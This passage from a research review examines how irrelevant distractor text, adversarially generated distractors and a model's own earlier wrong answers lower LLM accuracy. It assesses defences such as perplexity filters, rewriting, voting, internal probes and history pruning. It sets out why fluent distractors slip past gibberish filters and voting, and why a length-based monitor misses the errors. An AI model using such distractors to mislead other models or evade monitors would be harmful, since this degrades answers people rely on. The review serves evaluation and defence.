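| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Retail customer service with tools (TauBench) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

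Performance fell least on mathematics and most on tasks where the model has to work out which part of its context to rely on. In those tasks, the model may mistake a hard negative for evidence, so some of these failures may be closer to believing a false document than to losing track of the task.

The abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%". This is a relative drop in a harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which one very low score can pull far down. The model concerned, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's outputs, scored 0.8 on the retail task with hard negatives, and that score alone accounts for more than two thirds of the sum of reciprocals. The ordinary mean of the same 11 results still falls severely, from 48 to 27, or about 45%.

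Another of the paper's claims, that random content is enough to get past a model's safety training, does not match its own data. Lee and colleagues cite the fall on the bias test from 94.0 to 60.5, but the table above shows that this fall came with hard negatives, while the random document lowered the score by four points.

As the distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning tokens. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra tokens seem to come from checking text that might be relevant. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) placed a target problem among other problems and told five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to answer only the target. In mathematics, a moderate increase in the number of distractors made little difference, but accuracy dropped when the distractors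 shared the target's topic and needed a different operation. In a task that required following a chain of named items, similarity did no harm because the names in the question identified the right chain.

Shuffling the target problem's sentences together with those of the other problems lowered accuracy far more than adding text did. Mathematics accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1% with shuffling, although the prompt still contained every fact.

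### Rewarding a model for finding the useful part

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three open models. Better prompting made little difference to two of them, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, made those two clearly worse. Reinforcement learning on questions with distractors helped, and the researchers then added a "rationale-aware reward". The model gets this reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, which a judge model compares with the correct source. If only the final answer were rewarded, a lucky answer would receive the same reward as a well-grounded one.

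The extra reward had a modest effect against hard negatives. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score rose from 24.6 to 31.5 with ordinary rewards and to 33.4 with the new one. The corresponding scores for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model were 41.6, 42.3 and 44.4. With random documents, the smaller model's 11 scores under the new reward average about 45 by the paper's own method, but the paper prints the average as 55.5, which would be a far larger gain.

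### Models available in mid-2026

Irrelevant text still lowers the accuracy of newer and larger models. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Each model answered every version five times. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The largest drop was 27.3 points. The paper dates from August 2026, so the results don't cover models released that autumn.

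This effect is much larger than that of CatAttack's three sentences. The passages were made to look relevant, and the problems were hard enough that the models solved only 58.7% of them without a distractor. Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to check that every passage is irrelevant. In the CatAttack search, about 40% of the altered problems that the researchers checked no longer had the same meaning as the originals.

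Whether reasoning protects a model from distracting sentences depends partly on how the loss is measured. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability offers no protection. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference well within the margin of error. But the reasoning models started at 66.5% and the others at 44.3%, so the reasoning models lost about 17% of their correct answers and the others about 31%. The comparison includes only five models with no reasoning mode.

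The wrong answers were hard to spot. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the final answer followed from the stated reasoning nearly as often (84.6%, down from 85.9%). The loss was greatest on problems that the models had rated as easy. Resource use did not rise, so a monitor that flags unusually long responses would have missed these errors.

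A small model can write distractors that mislead stronger ones. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used self-play to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write distractors and to resist them. Its distractors cut the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by roughly 4 to 5 points.

### Why a gibberish filter misses fluent text

An obvious defence is to inspect the question before the model answers it. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. For tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, perplexity is

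$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If an ordinary question scores 20 and a string of gibberish scores 5,000, ten gibberish tokens in a 100-token prompt raise the overall perplexity only to about 35. A filter therefore has to score short stretches separately to detect the gibberish. But a fluent sentence on an unrelated subject might score only 30 on its own, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also reject many legitimate questions.

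A perplexity filter flags improbable text, so it can miss a distractor, which is harmful because it is irrelevant. Attacks that pick tokens using the target model's gradients tend to look like noise, as Freeman and colleagues point out, and a filter can detect that. In CatAttack, GPT-4o writes the candidate distractors, so other language models usually assign high probability to them.

### Rewriting the question first

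Paraphrasing has a similar weakness. Having a second model reword the question first may stop an attack that depends on exact tokens, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the irrelevant sentence. To remove the distraction, the second model has to delete that sentence as well as reword the rest.

Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, built a rewriting step of this kind. They show a model pairs of damaged and clean questions and have it write an instruction for turning one into the other. The model applies this instruction to each new question, and a second automatically written instruction guides the answer. With irrelevant sentences added to arithmetic problems, the results were:

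| Model and test | Clean question | With distractor | With distractor, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, average of six tests | 84.3% | 58.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o, AQUA | 79.5% | 70.9% | 78.0% |
| o1-mini, AQUA | 83.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini, AQUA | 85.4% | 80.7% | 81.5% |

Rewriting recovered much of the loss for the two ordinary models and almost nothing for the two reasoning models. AQUA has 254 questions here, so o3-mini's gain is only two questions. Rewriting also used 1.7 to 3 times as many tokens. On a test of common sense, it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions with distractors from 74.8% to 70.8%. The conditions also favoured rewriting, because GPT-4o wrote both the distractors and the correcting instructions, whereas an attacker would not supply matching examples in advance.

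Errors can also be corrected after the model answers. Freeman and colleagues had a larger model revise each answer under written rules, one of which was to ignore confusing details. With these revisions, a model that had not been trained against attacks did almost as well as the one they had trained against them. The method relies on the larger model being able to recognize and fix the errors, which is a safe assumption for single-digit sums but less safe for graduate economics.

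### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing makes several copies of a prompt, changes each one at random, and takes a majority vote over the answers. It suits attacks that stop working when a few characters change. If each of five copies independently has a 90% chance of a correct answer, the majority is right 99% of the time. If the distracting sentence survives in every copy and each copy's chance is only 40%, voting lowers accuracy to 32%.

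A plain English distractor is still readable after a few letters are changed, and the changes themselves can lower accuracy. In Mu and colleagues' tests, misspellings alone lowered GPT-3.5's arithmetic accuracy by 6.8 points. Deleting whole sentences at random could remove the distractor, but in a five-sentence question with one distractor, deleting one sentence would remove part of the problem four times out of five. Voting can't rely on the errors being scattered either. In Akimitsu's experiment, models with no reasoning mode gave slightly more consistent answers across five runs when the irrelevant passage was present, though more of those answers were wrong.

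### Detecting distraction inside the model

Internal signals may be better than the text itself for detecting distractors. Gupta and colleagues trained a small classifier on 30 measurements of a model's internal state as it reads a prompt. On problems held out from training, the classifier scored 0.924 for how often it ranked a prompt with highly similar distractors above its easier counterparts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking by prompt length scored 0.488, and ranking by the model's uncertainty while writing its answer scored 0.526. But Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty rose as they added up to ten hard negatives, so it may respond to heavier distraction.

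The held-out problems came from the same templates as the training problems. Detecting distraction is easier than undoing it. When Gupta and colleagues used the score to steer the model's internal state toward that of easier prompts, F1 scores on two sets of questions about long documents rose by an average of 0.42 points. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer on a 100-point scale.

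## Wrong answers left in the record of a long task

Besides distractors from outside, a model's context contains its own earlier answers, some of which are wrong. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that such mistakes lead to more in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models answered "yes" or "no" in their first word over 95% of the time, before doing any of the work these questions need. The models then justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677.

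The researchers then opened a new session and asked the same model about each false claim on its own. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for when an early mistake stays in the context and leads the model into further mistakes that it would not otherwise make. The percentages may be too high, because every claim checked was false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well.

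Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, this time inside the reasoning.

These answers were only a few sentences long. To tell whether mistakes also lead to more mistakes over hundreds of steps, researchers need to know how often a model would fail if its earlier mistakes had no effect.

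### A constant chance of error

The simplest baseline gives every step the same probability $p$ of success, independent of the steps before it, and treats a single wrong step as fatal. In the two-state model described earlier, this means that $a = 1-p$ and $r = 0$. The chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the length $H$ that the model completes with that probability:

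$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, $H$ is 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 steps at $p = 0.999$. When $p$ is close to 1, $H$ is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the achievable task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks is growing fast.

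In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord applied the same idea to software agents, measuring a task's length by the time a human needs for it. If an agent's chance of failure per minute is constant, its success rate has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 90% of nine-minute tasks. Ord called the evidence only suggestive, and in 2026 he concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

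A failure rate that falls during a task would be hard to reconcile with snowballing. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curve of success against task length can't establish such a fall. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average failure rate is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average rate among the remaining tasks is 2.2%, although the rate for each task hasn't changed. Zhao shows that many such curves are equally compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

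A more basic problem with using whole-task success to look for snowballing is that if one error is fatal, nothing after it can affect the score. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) overlooks this. It reports that success across 23,392 agent runs fell faster than a constant error rate predicts, and attributes the difference to agents persisting in their errors. But the constant-rate formula already assumes that no agent ever recovers, so persistence can't push success below it. Average success also rose slightly between the two groups with the longest tasks, from 50.5% to 52.1%, which doesn't fit an accelerating decline.

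### Wrong turns that follow wrong turns

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring every turn separately in medical conversations based on real patients' questions. GPT-5 gave wrong answers on 38.6% of turns that followed a wrong answer and 6.3% of turns that followed a right one. The other four models had error rates of 35–44% after a wrong answer and 8–22% after a right one.

A gap like this can appear even if earlier answers have no influence on later ones, because a wrong answer makes it more likely that the conversation is a hard one. Suppose one conversation in ten is hard, and a model gets half its answers wrong in hard conversations and 5% wrong in easy ones. If the answers are otherwise independent, the error rate is 29% after a wrong answer and 7% after a right one, which is not far from GPT-5's figures.

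*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) partly addresses this by studying only conversations about questions the model usually answers correctly when it gets all the information in one message. Between 70% and 90% of the errors in those conversations traced back to the model's earlier replies. Excluding questions that are too hard for the model makes the finding more convincing, but it also excludes many errors with other causes, so the share is probably lower in ordinary use. Sorting errors by apparent cause is also weaker evidence than changing the earlier replies and seeing what happens.

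### A running sum with an edited history

Sinha and colleagues did change them. They wanted a task with easy steps that required no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total without writing out its working.

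The researchers tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Under the constant-error model, that corresponds to a success rate of about 95.5% per turn. The models could look up numbers and add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when these were separate tasks, but they had difficulty combining the two while keeping track of the total.

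The 15-turn result counts only first mistakes, so it is not evidence of snowballing. To test for snowballing, the researchers used turn accuracy, which measures whether the model updated its total correctly, even if the total was already wrong. For example, if the true total is 50, the model has reported 60, and the next number is 7, then 67 counts as correct. This separates new mistakes from old ones carried forward. Turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on, so the constant-error model does not hold for this task.

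Accuracy could fall during a long task because the context grows longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the past answers are correct, any drop from turn 1 must come from length. Any further drop as the share of errors rises, with length unchanged, must come from the errors.

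Both causes lowered accuracy. At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it kept falling as the researchers added errors. They call the drop from added errors self-conditioning. It resembles exposure bias, but involves whole answers instead of single tokens.

When the history contained no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and the largest Qwen3) were nearly perfect. But even these models became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A larger model is better at continuing any pattern it finds, including a history full of wrong sums.

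The researchers looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because an agent that repeats a failed action may be copying its own history, or it may be unable to find a better one.

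### Thinking before each answer

Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, in which they write a reasoning trace before every answer. In this mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter what share of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue the text in front of it. Alternatively, the model may work on each turn more independently because the software deletes the reasoning traces of earlier turns. The researchers noticed that the traces did not refer back to earlier answers. A model that ignores its last total has to add up all the numbers again to get the new one. It can do that here because every word the user has named is still in the context, but in many real tasks the model has no other way to reach the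 answer.

The experiments can't separate the two explanations. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the prompt told them to write out their reasoning, but they differed from the Qwen3 thinking models in both respects, because they had not had the same training and their old reasoning stayed in the history. When the researchers removed the old reasoning, the models stopped reasoning altogether. The comparison also required artificial reasoning traces with errors built in, which may not resemble those a model writes itself.

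The result shows that a model can continue to work correctly with a long record of wrong answers in its context, which is recovery in the sense of the two-state model. Reasoning models are still not immune to errors in general, since a complete failed solution in the prompt can lower their accuracy.

Telling a model to check its work was less effective. Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify the previous total before each new step and recalculate it if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 in early turns, but the extra text soon filled its context and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

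### Corrupting and repairing single entries

In the running-sum task, the model gets a new message before each answer, but it writes a long table or list without such breaks. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) studies this case with a benchmark called SALT. Each question has one correct long answer, such as a matrix or a DNA sequence, so a program can mark every entry without a human or another model as judge.

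Across more than 50 models, entries late in an answer were less accurate than early ones. Where 15% of the earlier entries were wrong, later entries were correct only about half the time. This figure is observational, so difficult questions could account for both the early and the late errors. The marking program also compares entries by position, so if a model leaves one out, all the later entries count as wrong even if they are only one place off. Scores rose when Amit and colleagues aligned the model's entries with the correct ones before marking, so some of the apparent snowballing is an effect of the marking.

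To test causation, they used the DNA task, in which the model rewrites a sequence by swapping A with T and C with G. They picked a position in an answer the model had already written and edited some of the entries before it, changing correct ones to random wrong ones or wrong ones to the correct ones. The model then wrote the entry at that position again. They compared this new entry with what the same model wrote at the same position after its unedited text, in about 51,000 cases in total.

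The DNA task suits this experiment because each correct letter depends only on the question. A wrong 12th letter in the answer doesn't change what the 40th should be. In a logic puzzle, a later conclusion can depend on an earlier one, so editing the earlier one might change what should follow. Comparing each model with itself at the same position also removes differences in difficulty.

Corruption did more harm than repair did good. The table gives the average change in the chance of a correct entry, in percentage points. Each row adjusts for the change described in the other row:

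| Entries edited | After corruption | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the answer so far | −21.4 | +8.3 |
| Among the last ten | −16.4 | +2.5 |

The averages cover edits of many sizes, so the exact ratios mean little, but the direction was the same in every version of the analysis. Preventing an error should therefore help more than correcting it later.

Amit and colleagues also conclude that the correctness of the whole answer so far matters about twice as much as that of the last ten entries. Going from entirely wrong to entirely correct raises the chance of a correct next entry by about 37 percentage points for the whole answer and 19 for the last ten, but the whole answer includes far more entries. In an answer of 100 entries, correcting one distant entry raises the overall share of correct entries by one percentage point, which raises the chance of a correct next entry by about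 0.4 points. Correcting one of the last ten also raises the recent share by ten percentage points, for a total effect of about 2.3 points. By this rough calculation, one recent error does about six times as much harm as one distant error, but distant errors matter more in total because there are more of them.

The experiment shows that wrong entries cause later errors in this task, but not how. The model has to know which letter of the question comes next, and it may find its place by matching its recent output against the question. Random wrong letters would make that harder, so the later errors could come from the model losing its place rather than imitating the bad work in the record.

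Synthetic tasks have other limits. Amit and colleagues inserted errors at random, whereas a model's natural mistakes tend to be plausible and to fall in particular places. The running-sum and DNA tasks have only one correct way to proceed, and nothing in the environment signals a mistake. A programmer's agent may have several good plans to choose from and may be able to detect a mistake from a failed test. These experiments are good evidence that self-conditioning exists, but they can't show how much it contributes to failures in everyday work.

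### Length without errors

Amit and colleagues estimated the effect of answer length statistically, adjusting for the correctness of earlier entries, but did not vary length experimentally, so this part of the result is an association. With the adjustment, accuracy dropped by 43 percentage points as answers got longer, and 95% of that drop had appeared by about 67 entries. Without the adjustment, the drop was 50 points. They conclude that length adds only a limited background effect, while the correctness of earlier entries determines how the rest of the answer goes.

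The paper's own fitted curves suggest that this effect, though limited, is still large. Near the start of an answer, the predicted chance of a correct entry is 92% if all earlier entries are correct and 25% if all are wrong. At the greatest lengths, the predictions for all levels of correctness lie between 2% and 23%. So in this task, a perfect record would help a great deal early on and much less later. Perfect long answers were probably rare in the data, so the predictions for them are uncertain. In the running-sum task, the largest models were nearly perfect after about 100 correct turns, which suggests that the length effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

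Zhao found an effect of length that accumulated errors can't explain. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, each model solved a short version of a problem and a version with twice as many steps. Accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version in all four experiments. The shared steps came first, so mistakes in the added steps couldn't have caused the drop. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to contribute most, although for one model they added only 144 tokens.

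Later steps can also be harder than earlier ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with thinking switched off, keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step the model had to number the record, add two numbers and notice whether the record's code had appeared before. Errors in spotting repeated codes rose about sixfold after step 200. But the model got no worse at spotting repeats from only 5 or 40 steps back (it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second). The extra errors came from repeats 150 or 300 steps back, which could occur only late in the task, and from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. A rising error rate therefore doesn't show self-conditioning unless the late steps are as easy as the early ones.

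### Confidence scores and wrong entries

If wrong entries cause further errors, an obvious remedy is to find and remove them before the model continues. The probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens might help find them, because they require no extra computation and might be lower where the model has made a mistake.

In SALT, confidence scores were a poor guide to which entries were wrong. Amit and colleagues measured how often a correct entry got a higher confidence score than a wrong entry in the same answer. For many models, the rate was between 0.45 and 0.7, and guessing would give 0.5. Scores for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, were better at separating right from wrong. They can help a reader decide which lines to check, but they don't identify the entry to repair.

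Asking the models to rate their own entries worked less well than using token probabilities. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but made the confidence scores less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This loss in usefulness is given as 23% in the main text but as about 5% for reasoning models in an appendix.

These results look worse than GPT-4's 87% in the snowballing experiment, but the two tests gave the model different context. Zhang and colleagues asked about each false claim in a new session, without its original context. In SALT, the model computed its token probabilities with the earlier entries in context, and rated its own entries with the whole list in context. Checking claims in a new session may therefore catch errors that confidence scores miss, though no experiment here compared the two methods on the same answers.

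### Removing old history

A developer can also delete old answers without knowing which are wrong. Sinha and colleagues tried this on the running-sum task by keeping only the most recent turns in the context. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 stayed accurate for longer when they kept fewer turns. Keeping fewer turns both removes mistakes from the context and shortens it, so the test doesn't show which change helped. The task also suits this method because each new total depends only on the last total and the new number.

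Earlier turns are harder to discard in a conversation, because the user may have stated an important fact in them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) therefore tests removing only the model's earlier replies and keeping the user's messages. On math problems whose details the user revealed over several turns, this recovered part of the accuracy that models lose when they don't get the whole problem at once. In some of the conversations that improved, the model had invented a detail early on and, when its replies were kept, carried it through to the final answer.

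Another option is to replace the history with a summary. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which later questions are no harder than earlier ones. With the full history, accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns, but a verified summary of the current state preserved it. Because the summary is verified, it gives the model correct information as well as a shorter context. A summary that the model wrote from its own faulty history might preserve the mistakes.

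In Serval's ledger, a mistake persisted when nothing corrected it. Left alone, the model numbered its records without error in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the history to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept adding one correctly, so by turn accuracy it had made no new mistakes, even though every number was wrong. When a short reminder of the true count came before each message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

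Extra text can cause errors even when it is accurate and meant to help. Before each step, Serval listed the codes the model had already seen. With this list, the model spotted repeats somewhat better but lost count in all 20 runs. An irrelevant passage had the same effect on the count.

Removing a mistake from the history is riskier when the mistake has changed something outside the history. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task and not corrected it. They paused each agent two-thirds of the way through the task, edited the history in different ways, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured the share of the next few values that were correct at the end. A note identifying the mistake and giving the right value raised that share to 66%,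 compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

One plausible reason is that the new model treated the false entry as finished work and left the wrong value in place. But the two edits also differed in who appeared to supply the correct value and in whether the old value remained visible. Some of the difference may also have arisen because 71% of the runs reached their 24-step limit, possibly before the models finished their work.

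Pakhomov and colleagues ran a further experiment in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. After an agent changed a database, the researchers kept or undid the change and, independently, showed the next model a message reporting success or failure. The success message raised the completion rate from 38% to 49% when the change had been kept, but lowered it from 45% to 28% when the change had been undone.

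## A failed solution placed in the prompt

A failed solution to the problem at hand gives the model more to copy than the single wrong total in the running-sum task did. It contains an approach, a series of steps and a final answer. Developers often put earlier attempts, including failed ones, in the prompt on purpose. In self-refinement, a model gets its last attempt back and tries to improve it, and some systems pass one model's draft to another. These designs assume that a model does better when it can see an earlier attempt.

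*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 11 reasoning models and eight tasks. A failed solution in the context pulled new solutions towards a similar structure, an effect the paper calls contextual drag. Most of the models were affected, unlike the thinking models in the running-sum task, which had ignored their earlier errors.

### One or two wrong drafts

For the clean start, the model got only the problem. In the other conditions, it also got one or two wrong drafts by strong open models, without their reasoning traces. The prompt told the model to check each draft step by step, rule it correct or incorrect, and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas. These are some of the contrasting results:

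| Model | Test (number of problems) | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | AIME 2024 (10) | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 | HMMT 2025, another mathematics contest (21) | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model | AIME 2024 (10) | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU-Redux, general knowledge (569) | 58.9% | 22.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Game of 24, a number puzzle (653) | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
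| Qwen3, 8 billion | HMMT 2024 (16) | 21.9% | 22.3% | 27.0% |

Each model answered each problem 16 times. On AIME 2024, one wrong draft in the prompt cut GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers from 83 to 28 out of 160, while GPT-5 had only one fewer correct answer. But GPT-5's score fell by about six points on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The Gemini results are less reliable because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have the same score in six of 12 places, including all three for AIME 2025, which suggests a copying error.

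This test used only ten of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Cheng and colleagues kept a problem only if three strong open models had together produced at least two right and two wrong answers to it. This guarantees a supply of plausible wrong drafts and leaves room for scores to rise or fall. The selection makes the drop look larger than it would on a whole exam, but it doesn't create the drop, because both conditions use the same problems. GPT-OSS-20B scored 72.7% on all 30 problems without a draft. If wrong drafts hurt it only on the chosen ten, its score on the full exam would fall by about 11 points, compared with 34 on those ten.

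Ten problems are also too few to say much about mathematics in general. The paper's margins of error are too narrow to rely on. For GPT-OSS-20B on the general-knowledge questions without a draft, the stated margin is ±0.04 points, but random variation across 16 answers to each of 569 questions would give at least ±0.5. The best evidence comes from the two largest sets, MMLU-Redux and Game of 24. All eight open models lost at least 20 points on each when the prompt included one wrong draft.

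### How much the checking instruction matters

Much of GPT-OSS-20B's drop in mathematics scores came from the instruction to check the draft. When Cheng and colleagues removed that instruction but left the wrong draft in the prompt, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 17.5% to 41.3%. The model still scored lower than it did from a clean start, but the gap shrank from 34 points to 11. The other three mathematics sets show the same pattern.

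Checking helped other models. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA), Nvidia's 32-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 49.4% with the instruction to check and 39.4% without it, compared with 66.8% from a clean start. The wrong draft did harm under both prompts, but the amount of contextual drag depended on the prompt as well as the model. The paper doesn't explain why checking hurt GPT-OSS-20B so badly.

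### Measuring a copied structure

A wrong draft might lower a model's score by confusing it, so a lower score doesn't show that the model copied anything. To measure copying, Cheng and colleagues used Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. Any answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels a node.

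Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and suppose the wrong draft is ((1 + 2) × 3) × 4, which makes 36. Here are two correct answers:

- ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4 has a distance of 1 from the draft. Replacing the inner × with + is enough.
- (1 + 3) × (2 + 4) has a distance of 4. It requires deleting the inner ×, inserting a + that joins the last two numbers, and relabelling the 2 as 3 and the 3 as 2.

The researchers compared each wrong draft with correct answers to the same puzzle, some written after the model saw the draft and some written from a clean start. The answers written after seeing the draft were closer to it on average. Since both kinds of answer were correct, the shorter distance is a sign of similarity rather than error. The result held when the researchers deleted the sentence that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas.

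A low average distance from the draft could also come from a model that made exact copies of the wrong draft half the time and ignored it otherwise. But the gap generally remained among answers in which the model had judged the draft incorrect. Most of those answers were correct, so they couldn't be exact copies of a wrong draft. The remaining gap is therefore better evidence that models borrow part of a draft's structure.

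Models also often repeat a planted wrong answer outright. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models multiple-choice science questions, with the same wrong option planted as the model's own answer in five earlier turns. Between 65% and 94% of the models' wrong answers repeated the planted option, compared with the 33% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Larger models were also vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% in accuracy on spatial puzzles when a wrong answer appeared as their own earlier reply.

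Models also copy drafts that are correct. Nam and colleagues showed models a correct program for each of five coding problems. In 50 attempts at each of three of these problems, Sonnet 4.6 had originally written 13, three and 27 different programs. After five turns containing the sample program, its 50 attempts at each problem were identical.

### When the draft is known to be wrong

If models copied wrong drafts only because they failed to notice the errors, a warning should fix the problem. Cheng and colleagues wrote a version of the prompt that repeatedly called the draft incorrect and told the model not to copy its answer. Separately, they went back to the runs without a warning and picked out those in which the model had itself ruled the draft incorrect:

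| Model and test | No draft | Wrong draft | Prompt says it is wrong | Model judges it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Game of 24 | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 79.0% |

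The paper is right that a warning is not enough, but its conclusion leaves out how much the results vary. The warning recovered most of the loss for GPT-OSS-20B on Game of 24 and none of it on AIME 2024. It made GPT-OSS-120B worse on all four mathematics sets. The warning prompt still included an instruction to check the draft, which may cause some of the remaining loss.

On general-knowledge questions, five of the six models tested did better with a draft marked wrong than with no draft, because the warning rules out one of the multiple-choice options. The science questions are also multiple-choice, but all six models did worse on them with the draft than without it, so the draft's influence outweighed the benefit of ruling out an option.

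The last column includes only runs in which the model caught the error. A model is more likely to catch an error in a problem it understands, so these scores are probably inflated. That may be why Nemotron appears to do better with a wrong draft than with none. Even in these runs, GPT-OSS-20B scored far lower on AIME 2024 than it did without a wrong draft, so for that model at least, catching the error was often not enough to recover from it.

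### Revising the same answer repeatedly

Cheng and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B in a self-refinement loop, and its accuracy gradually declined. When the model instead wrote independent solutions and a majority vote picked the answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of solutions.

The two-state model from the start of this report predicts such a decline from the single-draft results. With a correct draft in the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.1% on the AIME 2024 subset, and with a wrong one 17.5%. If $c_t$ is the share of correct answers in round $t$, then

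$$c_{t+1} = 0.731\,c_t + 0.175\,(1 - c_t)$$

Revision makes 27% of the correct drafts wrong and corrects only 18% of the wrong ones. At these rates, accuracy would fall from 51.9% to 46% after one revision and 43% after two, and settle at 39%. This estimate is rough because the drafts in the experiment came from other models and the formula treats all problems as equally hard.

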